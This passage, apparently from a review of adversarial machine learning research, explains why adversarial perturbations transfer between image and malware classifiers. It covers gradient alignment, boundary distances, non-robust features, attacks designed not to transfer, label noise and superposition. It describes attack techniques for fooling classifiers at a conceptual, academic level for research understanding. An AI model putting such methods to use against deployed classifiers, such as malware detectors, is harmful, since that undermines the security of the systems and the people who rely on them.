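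The size of the target's gradient also matters. If B's weight vector had a length of 20 instead of 2, A's perturbation would flip B's prediction at ε = 0.5 despite the poor alignment, and B's own attack would need only ε = 0.05. The size of the source's gradient does not appear in the formula because the attacker uses only its direction.

Demontis and colleagues add how much the source's loss would vary if the source were retrained on different examples of the same kind, a third factor that is not in the formula. A real attack takes many steps and can end on a peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular examples the source was trained on. If the peak disappears when the training examples change, the target probably doesn't have it either.

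### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images, attacked 1,000 other images, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. For each of five learning methods they trained a complex version and a simpler one, mostly by varying regularisation, a training penalty on large weights. The table shows each version's error rate under white-box attack at an L2 budget of 1, and the average error its perturbations caused on twelve kinds of target at a budget of 2.

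| Method | White-box error, complex | White-box error, simple | Error on targets, complex source | Error on targets, simple source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

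In every comparison, the complex version of a model was easier to attack than the simple one, but perturbations computed on it caused fewer errors on other models. The complex linear support vector machine is the clearest case. A white-box attack made it wrong on 96% of images, but perturbations computed on it with twice the budget caused an average error of only 22% on other models. Perturbations computed on the simple versions still caused average errors of 39% to 64% when those versions were trained on a fifth as many images.

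Alignment predicted much of the difference between pairs in how well attacks transferred. Two complex linear machines trained on separate images had an average cosine of 0.14. At a budget of 1, a perturbation from one caused 9% error on the other, about a tenth of the white-box rate. Two simple linear machines had a cosine of 0.88, and the transferred attack caused 14% error, about three quarters of the 19% caused by the white-box attack. Over all pairs with a usable gradient, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error. A perfect correlation was unlikely because the formula predicts the loss, not the error rate.

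In the second test, on a collection of Android apps, the attacker added up to 30 features to each malicious app to make it look harmless. The same patterns appeared, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.69. Features in this dataset are either present or absent, so an attacker can't make the very small changes for which the linear approximation works best.

Random forests had no gradient for the formula to use, but the digit attacks fooled them easily. At a budget of 1, attacks from most sources caused about 50% error on the forests and 14% or less on the neural networks. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such small thresholds probably also explain why Katzir and Elovici's digit examples fooled 74% of random forests but only 8% of networks. Forests did much better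 on the malware task, where the attack changed only a few features and so did not affect most of the trees.

### Perpendicular gradients and neighbouring boundaries

The alignments in the digit experiment ranged from 0.12 to 0.88. Liu and colleagues measured far lower alignments between their five ImageNet networks. These were 0.03 to 0.04 among the three ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each of the others, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and each ResNet. They described the gradients as almost orthogonal and took this as evidence against the idea that perturbations transfer because the networks have similar weights.

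By the first-order formula, if the cosine is 0.02, a transferred perturbation raises the target's loss by only 2% as much as a white-box one. In the example with two linear scorers, B would flip at ε = 25 instead of 5. Yet about 80% of Liu and colleagues' large untargeted perturbations transferred.

Part of the answer is that a cosine of 0.02, though small, is well above chance. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.0026 for 150,528 dimensions. This cosine is as often negative as positive, so its average over many images is close to zero. The measured averages, over 100 images, are all positive and about 4 to 15 times the typical size of a random cosine. A random direction would typically flip scorer B at around ε = 190, if at all. VGG-16's gradient is a much worse direction for attacking a ResNet than the ResNet's own gradient, but much better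 than a random direction.

Liu and colleagues moved each image in a single step along one network's gradient, by a root-mean-square distance of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. The other networks were 11% to 25% accurate on these images in nearly every case, compared with about two thirds or more under noise of the same size.

Gradient alignment cannot explain why attacks transferred much better in one direction than the other between GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. In the first-order account, the network that was fooled more often must have had larger gradients or smaller margins.

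Liu and colleagues also drew the networks' decision boundaries on a plane through input space that contained one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it. At each point they recorded the label that each network assigned. For each of the five networks, the points labeled "anemone fish" formed a region around the original photograph, and the boundaries of the five regions lay close together.

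For all five networks, including the four whose gradients were almost perpendicular to VGG-16's, the edge was closer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. It was also closer in the opposite direction, where the probability of the correct label should at first rise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to curvature: the gradient changes so much over a long distance that its value at the starting point is no longer a good guide. The cosine between two networks' gradients at the original image describes only the first small step, while the position of the edge depends on how the network behaves much further out.

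The region where VGG-16 labelled the image correctly had a small hole, in which VGG-16 gave a wrong label and the other four networks did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may partly explain why tiny perturbations transfer much less often than larger ones. An attack that stops at the nearest error ends up in the hole, while one that goes further crosses an edge that all five networks have in roughly the same place. The drawing shows only one image and two of 150,528 dimensions, so we can't tell from it how common such holes are.

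The networks often agreed on the wrong answer as well. For the large untargeted perturbations computed on VGG-16, when two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. With 999 wrong labels available, that is far more than chance. Far from the original image, the networks gave different labels, even the three ResNets. Across the whole slice, no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a targeted attack that moves along a single gradient will usually miss its chosen label however far it goes.

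### Measuring the distance between boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used many images to measure how close different models' decision boundaries are to each other. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits. From each test image they moved in three directions: towards the nearest image with a different label, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random point that the model put in another class. In each direction they recorded the distance to the first model's boundary and how much nearer or further the second model's boundary was.

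For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to the source model's boundary. With logistic regression as the source, for example, the boundary was about 4 units away in the direction of the nearest differently labelled image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. The main exception was the support vector machine, which had much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because they built it as a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers.

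Between two neural networks, the average distance to the source's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap between the boundaries was 0.32. For two linear scorers with equal margins and weight vectors of equal length, a target boundary 0.32 further away would mean an alignment of about 0.84. The comparison is rough, because the average gap also includes images for which the target's boundary is nearer. Still, 0.84 is close to the 0.65 to 0.80 that Demontis and colleagues measured between neural networks trained on separate sets of digits, and far above the 0.01 to 0.04 on ImageNet. Results on digits are therefore a poor guide to how far an attacker has to move a photograph.

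Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the target with an adversarially trained network. The average gap rose from 0.32 to 0.63, so an attacker needed a distance of about 2.27 to reach the target's boundary, well within the budget of 5. They concluded that this kind of training had barely moved the boundary and had mainly damaged the gradients that a white-box attacker relies on.

### Counting the directions that work

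So far the attacker has used one direction for each image. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would fool a network. They reasoned that two networks with many such directions are more likely to share some.

A step can fool the network without following the gradient exactly. If a step of length m along the gradient fools it, a longer step of length ε at an angle to the gradient also works, provided the cosine of that angle is at least m/ε. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, in d dimensions, the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions whose cosine with the gradient is at least α is 1/α², rounded down, or d if that is smaller. A larger budget ε therefore gives the attacker more directions to choose from. Scorer A flips at m = 0.5, so a budget of 1 requires a cosine of at least 0.5 and allows four such directions, while a budget of 5 requires only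 0.1 and allows 100.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so Tramèr and colleagues constructed such directions for each digit image, with an L2 budget of 5, and tested them. They checked which directions fooled the source network and which also fooled a second network. They also drew random perturbations from the space that the successful directions span.

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random perturbations that fool the source | Random perturbations that fool the target |
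|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. For these networks, more than half of the source's directions also worked on the target, compared with about one in seven for the convolutional pair. These are averages over images, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200 directions on the fully connected source. The same experiment with Android malware found an average of 42 separate sets of feature changes that fooled the source, of which 22 also fooled the target.

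The convolutional result is more relevant to image recognition, and it shows why white-box attacks can succeed often but transfer only modestly. The source network has many adversarial directions, any one of which is enough for a white-box attacker, but only about two of them also work against the target. Each experiment used one pair of small networks on an easy task, so the exact proportions are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which transfer fails even though both models are vulnerable.

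### Why it helps to go past the boundary

The smallest perturbation that fools the source network often fails on other networks, and the distances Tramèr and colleagues measured show why. The source's boundary was at an average distance of 1.64, and an attacker who stopped there would often fall a few tenths short of the target's boundary. Using the whole budget of 5 would usually take the attacker past both boundaries.

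Tramèr and colleagues also tried a method that searches for an adversarial example only within the region where the source is exactly linear. It succeeded on the source for 93% of the digit images, but only 17% of its successful examples transferred, compared with 95% for a single gradient step of length 5. To improve transfer, Demontis and colleagues used an attack that looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the source most confidently wrong, rather than the smallest one that fools it.

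The better the gradients are aligned, the less extra distance an attacker has to cover. With an alignment of 0.84, an attacker has to go about 20% past the source's boundary to reach a similar target's. At 0.1, the target's boundary is ten times as far away as the source's, and at 0.02 it is fifty times as far, if the linear approximation still holds at that distance. A change that large may be plainly visible.

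Liu and colleagues measured how far images had to be changed along VGG-16's gradient to fool ResNet-152. Every image fooled both networks at some distance, but the largest root-mean-square change needed was about 81 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the common limit of 16/255 allows at most 16. Noise of about 37 is enough to make ResNet-152 wrong on a third of images, so a change of 81 may work as much by damaging the picture as by exploiting anything the two networks have in common.

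## Features that different networks share

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that perturbations transfer between trained networks largely because of the data. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, some too faint for people to notice, and an attack that reverses one of these patterns affects every network that relies on it.

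### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry something in a picture looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their definitions are for two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1.

A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

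A useful feature is also robust if this agreement survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows, chosen separately for each input:

average of [the lowest value of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but an attacker can remove or reverse its agreement with the label. Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1. The agreement stays at or above 0.5, so ear shape is robust. If a fine texture has an average agreement of 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the agreement falls to −0.5 and the texture becomes evidence for the wrong class.

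Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps predict the label, so a network trained to recognize animals will use the texture of the fur as well as the shape of the ears. An attacker changes the texture in the picture itself, so the same picture can also fool a second network, but only if that network uses the same texture.

### Training on mislabelled pictures

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and used it to perturb its own training pictures. For each picture, say of a dog, they chose another label, say "cat", computed a small perturbation that made the network classify it as "cat", and relabelled the perturbed picture "cat". To a person, the resulting pictures look ordinary but have the wrong labels. They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels.

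The researchers made two versions of the training set. In one, they chose each picture's new label at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule that, for example, labeled every dog "cat". The table shows the new networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal photographs into nine classes. Random guessing would score 10% and 11%, respectively.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
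|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them about real cats. The fixed-rule version gives lower accuracy but better evidence. Every picture labelled "cat" in it shows a dog, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The new network classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly because it had learned to recognise something in the perturbations that real cats also have.

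Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled more often. One would expect this if both results depend on how readily an architecture picks up the ResNet-50's non-robust features, although five architectures are a small sample for a trend.

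In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) add a sixth point to the trend line. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from "bugs" such as overfitting, and that an architecture may be unable to learn a feature that the data contain. But they argue that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples.

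### Leaked visible cues

A network could also learn from mislabelled pictures if a perturbation towards "cat" makes a picture slightly more cat-like, in ways that a person could recognise if they were stronger. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can move it by 0.1. With random new labels, pushing each picture towards its new label raises the average agreement between the feature and the label from 0 to 0.1, and a network could learn to recognise cats from that alone. With the fixed rule, the agreement starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong label.

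In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the mislabelled pictures using only ten features. The features came from another linear classifier, trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, and are simple enough that their robustness can be proved. The new classifier classified 23.5% of the clean test pictures correctly when the training labels were random, but only 6.81% when they followed the fixed rule, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing.

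Goh concludes that robust features can explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. But the 88% appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage of robust features could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. The share could be larger still, because features from a deeper robust network might carry more leaked information than ten linear features.

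Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one reason they made the fixed-rule version. Goh found no leakage in that version and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of its accuracy. The random-label figures are therefore weaker evidence, but the main argument still holds.

The size of the effect is less certain. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments and got 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with the fixed rule. Both results are well above 10%, but the fixed-rule result is half what Ilyas and colleagues reported.

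Springer and colleagues also asked what the non-robust features look like. They tested the fixed-rule networks on pictures altered so that only robust features were useful. A network that had learned only invisible artefacts should do no better than chance on these. Accuracy was 22% to 24% on nine classes of animal photographs, about twice the chance rate, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. They infer that many non-robust features respond to small, visible parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a slightly robust network should be a good source for transfer attacks, and they found that it was.

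### Moving an image towards another class's average

If the shared weakness lies in the data, an attacker should be able to find it without any network at all. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, subtracted one average from the other, and moved every test image a distance of 4 along the difference, towards the other digit:

x′ = x − ε · y · (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

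Here m₊ and m₋ are the two class averages and ε is 4. Some of the shifted images contain a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily. The table shows the results for four kinds of model. The quadratic model scores products of pairs of pixels as well as single pixels.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cosine Δ | Shift carries through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
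| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The last two columns correspond to the conditions of a theorem. Tramèr and colleagues write each model as w · φ(x) + b, a linear score applied to a transformed input φ(x). In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The vector d is half the difference between the two class averages after φ is applied. The first condition is that the weights w point noticeably along d, with the cosine Δ between them well above the model's error rate. All four models meet this condition, and every linear or quadratic model that failed it was inaccurate on this task.

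The second condition is about what φ does to the shift. Let α be how far the transformed image moves along d towards the other class, and β how far it moves sideways, both in multiples of d's length. The theorem requires

average α ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average |β|

When α is 1, an average image moves to the midpoint between the classes. The second term requires extra movement to make up for any sideways drift, and it requires less when w is better aligned with d. If both conditions hold, the shift is certain to fool the model on some inputs.

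The theorem's guarantee is weak because it covers only "some inputs", and the measured accuracies are much more alarming. However, the second condition holds for quadratic models whatever their weights, so any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic model share a weakness on this task. The convolutional network fails the second condition because its layers turn the shift away from d. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted images, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

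The method also worked on all ten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the same four kinds of model fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one. On Android malware, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. The average of all malicious apps is probably not a valid program, so the shift does not depend on the average resembling a real example.

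In both digit experiments, the convolutional network resisted best. It is also the closest of the four to the networks people use on photographs, so the class-average direction is probably only a small part of what image classifiers share.

### Fooled alike or fooled differently

Shared features should push two networks towards the same wrong answer. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this on three ten-class datasets. They took adversarial examples that had fooled the source network and sorted them by whether the target network gave the correct label, the source's wrong label, or a different wrong label.

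When an adversarial example computed on one network (the source) also fooled another (the target), the target usually gave the same wrong label as the source. If the target had picked among the nine wrong labels at random, the two would have matched about one time in nine. The more often a source's examples fooled a target, the more often the two gave the same wrong label, with a correlation above 0.99.

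But some mistakes always differed between networks. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, targeted one-step attacks led two networks to make different mistakes about 20% of the time, even when the networks had the same design and initial weights and differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. Larger perturbations produced more shared mistakes but did not reduce the different ones.

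Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbed picture of a cat can contain non-robust features of both "dog" and "frog", and that one network gives more weight to the "dog" features and another to the "frog" features. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures so that one network gave a chosen wrong label and a second network gave a different one. This worked on more than 90% of the pictures. They then trained new networks on the same pictures, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, once with the first network's wrong labels and once with the second's. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on clean pictures.

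| Networks fooled | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | First network's | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | Second network's | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In most cases a new network could learn from either set of labels, so the pictures did contain features of two wrong classes at once. The 10.2% is no better than guessing, although Waseda and colleagues count it as a success. The same combination reached 53.7% on STL-10, so something may have gone wrong in the training run that gave 10.2%. The whole experiment is also open to Goh's objection, because they chose the labels at random. His 23.5% is well below most of these figures, but it is only a lower bound.

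By the same reasoning, an attack on several networks at once should favour the features they share. Waseda and colleagues computed targeted examples for 5,000 pictures on a ResNet-18 alone, and then on the ResNet-18 together with a DenseNet-121. When they added the second network, the number of examples on which VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 rose from 426 to 842, but the number that failed to fool the ResNet-18 itself also rose, from 414 to 1,988. The joint attack apparently made less use of features that only the ResNet-18 used, which a white-box attacker can exploit but which are of little use against other networks.

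### The training task matters too

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They built one dataset that kept only the robust features of CIFAR-10 pictures and another that kept only the non-robust features used by a classifier trained with labels. They trained networks on each dataset in four ways, three of which used no labels, and added a simple linear classifier to the networks from those three. The table gives the accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved on ordinary pictures.

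| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Contrastive: match altered copies of a picture | 0.791 | 0.433 |
| Masked: fill in hidden patches | 0.896 | 0.307 |
| Diffusion: remove added noise | 0.831 | 0.512 |

Non-robust features worked nearly as well as whole pictures for training with labels, but much worse for the other training methods. Li, Wang and colleagues call these features shortcuts tied to a training method. Architecture could explain some of the drop, since the masked and diffusion methods used different kinds of network. But the contrastive method used the same ResNet-18 design as training with labels and still fell to 0.433.

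Li, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Ilyas and colleagues' claim that networks share non-robust features should therefore be limited to networks that have learned a similar task from similar data. An attacker who knows which pictures a target network was trained on, but not the training method, may still choose a poor source network.

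### Overlapping features inside a network

More recently, researchers have looked for the shared weakness in how networks store features. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that their side effects add up in favour of the wrong class.

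In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether this produces transfer. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in a list of numbers, after passing the list through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. When the layer instead had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

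One experiment varied how the inputs were correlated and tested whether attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs from pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks settled on nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Features that are often active together interfere with each other most, so training moves them apart, and enough of these constraints leave only one good arrangement. Every network was vulnerable to attacks computed on it, but whether those attacks also worked on the other networks depended on the correlations in the data.

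Those rates come from an artificial task. In image transformers, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in the last layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the true and target ones. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when they squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, which also cut accuracy on unattacked images to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. In both cases, networks trained from different starting weights had similar patterns of overlap, which would favour transfer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause.

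Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think that superposition, the overlap of features in a network's activations, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that it also explains why networks learn from mislabelled pictures. In their account, a perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of overlapping features that are useful on real pictures. Their evidence from full-sized networks is indirect. They found that the activations of ResNet-18s trained to resist attacks were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less overlap, but they could not change the overlap in such a network to test whether attacks became harder.

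## Perturbations that fool one network and no other

A network can also have weaknesses that other networks don't share. Two constructions show this most directly. One is an attack that avoids whatever the source network has in common with other networks. The other is a task on which two accurate but fragile models share no weakness for an ordinary attack to find.

### An attack that avoids transfer on purpose

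Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, suspected that ordinary targeted attacks transfer partly by accident. An attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a plane follows that network's gradient towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which will also affect any other network that associates blue with planes. Nakkiran looked for perturbations that don't add features associated with the target class.

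The construction uses one source network f and ten siblings f₁ to f₁₀, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For a picture x with true label y and a chosen wrong label t, the attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten siblings

The first term moves the source network's prediction towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the sibling networks' confidence in the right label high. The method is otherwise ordinary projected gradient descent with ten steps.

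Nakkiran then trained a new ResNet-18, which had played no part in the attack, and counted how often it gave the chosen wrong label.

| Budget | Attack | Success on the source | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Avoiding transfer lowers the attack's success rate on the source network by at most one percentage point. Such a small drop is somewhat surprising, because these networks have the same design and training data, and ordinary attacks transfer well between them.

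The two linear scorers from earlier, with weight vectors of length 2 and a cosine of 0.1, suggest why. To lower A's score without changing B's, an attacker has to remove the part of A's gradient that lies along B's. The remaining part has length 2 × √(1 − 0.1²) = 1.99, so A flips at ε = 0.503 instead of 0.5. Even with a cosine of 0.84, the remaining length is 1.09 and A flips at ε = 0.92, which is within the limit for an attacker allowed several times the minimum perturbation. Leaving the scores of ten other linear scorers unchanged would rule out at most ten of the 3,072 independent directions in which a CIFAR-10 picture can change.

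### What a new network learns from these pictures

Nakkiran also repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures, using the fixed rule. The attack pushed every training picture towards the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so a dog was labelled "frog". Nakkiran then trained a new network on these pictures. The table shows how that network labelled unmodified test pictures.

| Perturbations in the training pictures | Gave the true label | Gave the next label in the list |
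|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network was trained on dogs that had Nakkiran's perturbations and the label "frog", so it classified real dogs as frogs, as a person taught from the same pictures would. The perturbations contained nothing about real frogs that the network could have learned instead of the dogs' visible features.

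Crawford, Khanna and colleagues got the same result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). When they switched from ordinary perturbations to Nakkiran's kind, accuracy on real pictures fell from 33.4% to 7.8% with the fixed rule and from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels.

Ilyas and colleagues had described two possibilities. Adversarial examples could exploit flaws in a particular classifier, or they could exploit patterns that help to classify pictures correctly. Nakkiran concluded that both kinds exist, and that the method of attack determines which kind one finds.

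Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they saw the result as support for their own view. New networks learn nothing from perturbations that don't fool them, as one would expect if networks are fooled by the same features they learn from.

This is fair, but the two findings are not really independent. The ten siblings had learned from real frogs, so they would probably have responded to any pattern in a perturbation that was common to real frogs, and the attack would have removed it. That was likely to leave little for a new network to learn.

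Another claim in the reply fits Nakkiran's numbers less well. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their fixed-rule pictures follow the hidden pattern more than the visible object. Nakkiran's L2 figures are consistent with this, at 33.2% for the pattern and 27.3% for the object. But with L∞ perturbations the figure for the object was higher, at 40.4% against 23.7%, so the preference may depend on the kind of attack.

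### Black squares and white squares

In Nakkiran's other example, the data contain no fragile pattern in any ordinary sense. Each picture is a plain black or white square, with every pixel set to −1 for black or +1 for white, plus random noise of up to 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that checks whether the square is dark or light can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel.

A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these squares was far more fragile. It was still robust after one pass through the training data. By the end of training, it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture.

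The network becomes vulnerable because it fits the wrong labels. A black square labelled "white" has many correctly labelled black squares around it, so the network's output has to change from one answer to the other over a very short distance. Nakkiran found that the pixel noise is also essential. Without it, all the black squares would be identical, and no network could label some of them differently. Engstrom and colleagues add that ordinary networks stay robust on this task if there is no label noise or overfitting.

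The example also exposed a problem with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature, which Nakkiran calls vacuous. For any robust feature, such as the brightness of a square, one can construct another function that has the same values on every real picture but very different values on pictures that differ only slightly from real ones. This function counts as a useful non-robust feature under the definition, so every dataset has such features, including the squares. Replying to a similar point from Goh, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their theory allows features that mix a useful part with a useless one, but argued that their experiments rule these out as the explanation. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would fail on real ones, and theirs did not.

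### How much fragility label noise can explain

Mislabelled examples are common in real datasets, so this cause could matter outside the toy example. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that it affects every classifier that fits a noisy training set exactly, whatever its design. Let η be the share of wrong labels, ρ the perturbation budget, and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. If the number of training examples is at least

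(8N/η) × log(2N/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, at least a quarter of inputs have an adversarial example within the budget. The idea is that, with so many examples, every well-populated ball contains a mislabelled one, and an attacker can move any other input in the ball onto it.

The adversarial example that the proof finds is a mislabelled training picture. It transfers to every network that has fitted the same training set, because they all give the picture the same wrong label, but there is no reason for it to transfer to a network trained on other examples. This kind of fragility therefore depends more on the training set than on the network. Nakkiran describes only one network trained on the squares, so we don't know whether its perturbations would transfer in the same way.

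The theorem falls far short of explaining real networks, though. By Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate, it would require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images for handwritten digits with ρ = 0.2, yet label noise does visible harm with 50,000. They also prove that nobody can improve the bound much without assuming something about the data or the training method. Something in the way networks learn must therefore spread the damage well beyond the mislabelled points. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) also finds that trained classifiers are much more fragile than the memorised errors alone would make them. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make a model extremely fragile even when the true rule is robust.

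The problem is probably less severe for ordinary datasets than for the squares. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, errors made by human labellers did less harm than random errors at the same rate.

### A task on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues tested the informal hypothesis that if two models are both accurate on a task and both vulnerable to white-box attacks, adversarial examples computed on one will fool the other. They called it pessimistic because it would mean that a model can resist transferred attacks only if it also resists white-box ones.

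The hypothesis seemed to hold on ordinary pictures of 3s and 7s. A linear model and a quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, were both over 98% accurate, and one-step perturbations with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels in the centre of every picture. In a 3, they made one pixel positive and the other negative. In a 7, they gave both pixels the same sign. The digit was therefore related to the signs by the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both"), since a picture was a 3 when exactly one of the pixels was positive.

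| Digit | Possible signs of the two pixels | Sign of their product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | + − or − + | Negative |
| 7 | + + or − − | Positive |

If the two arrangements for each digit are equally common, each pixel is positive half the time in both classes and does not predict the label on its own. A linear model can only add up separate pixels, so it does not use the pair and still relies on the strokes of the digit. The quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels, which predicts the label perfectly.

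Each model is still easy to attack, but in a different way. The ordinary gradient attack fools the linear model by changing the strokes, but this leaves the product unchanged, so the quadratic model keeps its answer. An attacker can fool the quadratic model by flipping the sign of one centre pixel, which reverses the sign of the product, but the linear model then keeps its answer. (The paper describes flipping the sign of both pixels, but that would leave the product unchanged.) Neither attack transfers, so the hypothesis is false as a general rule.

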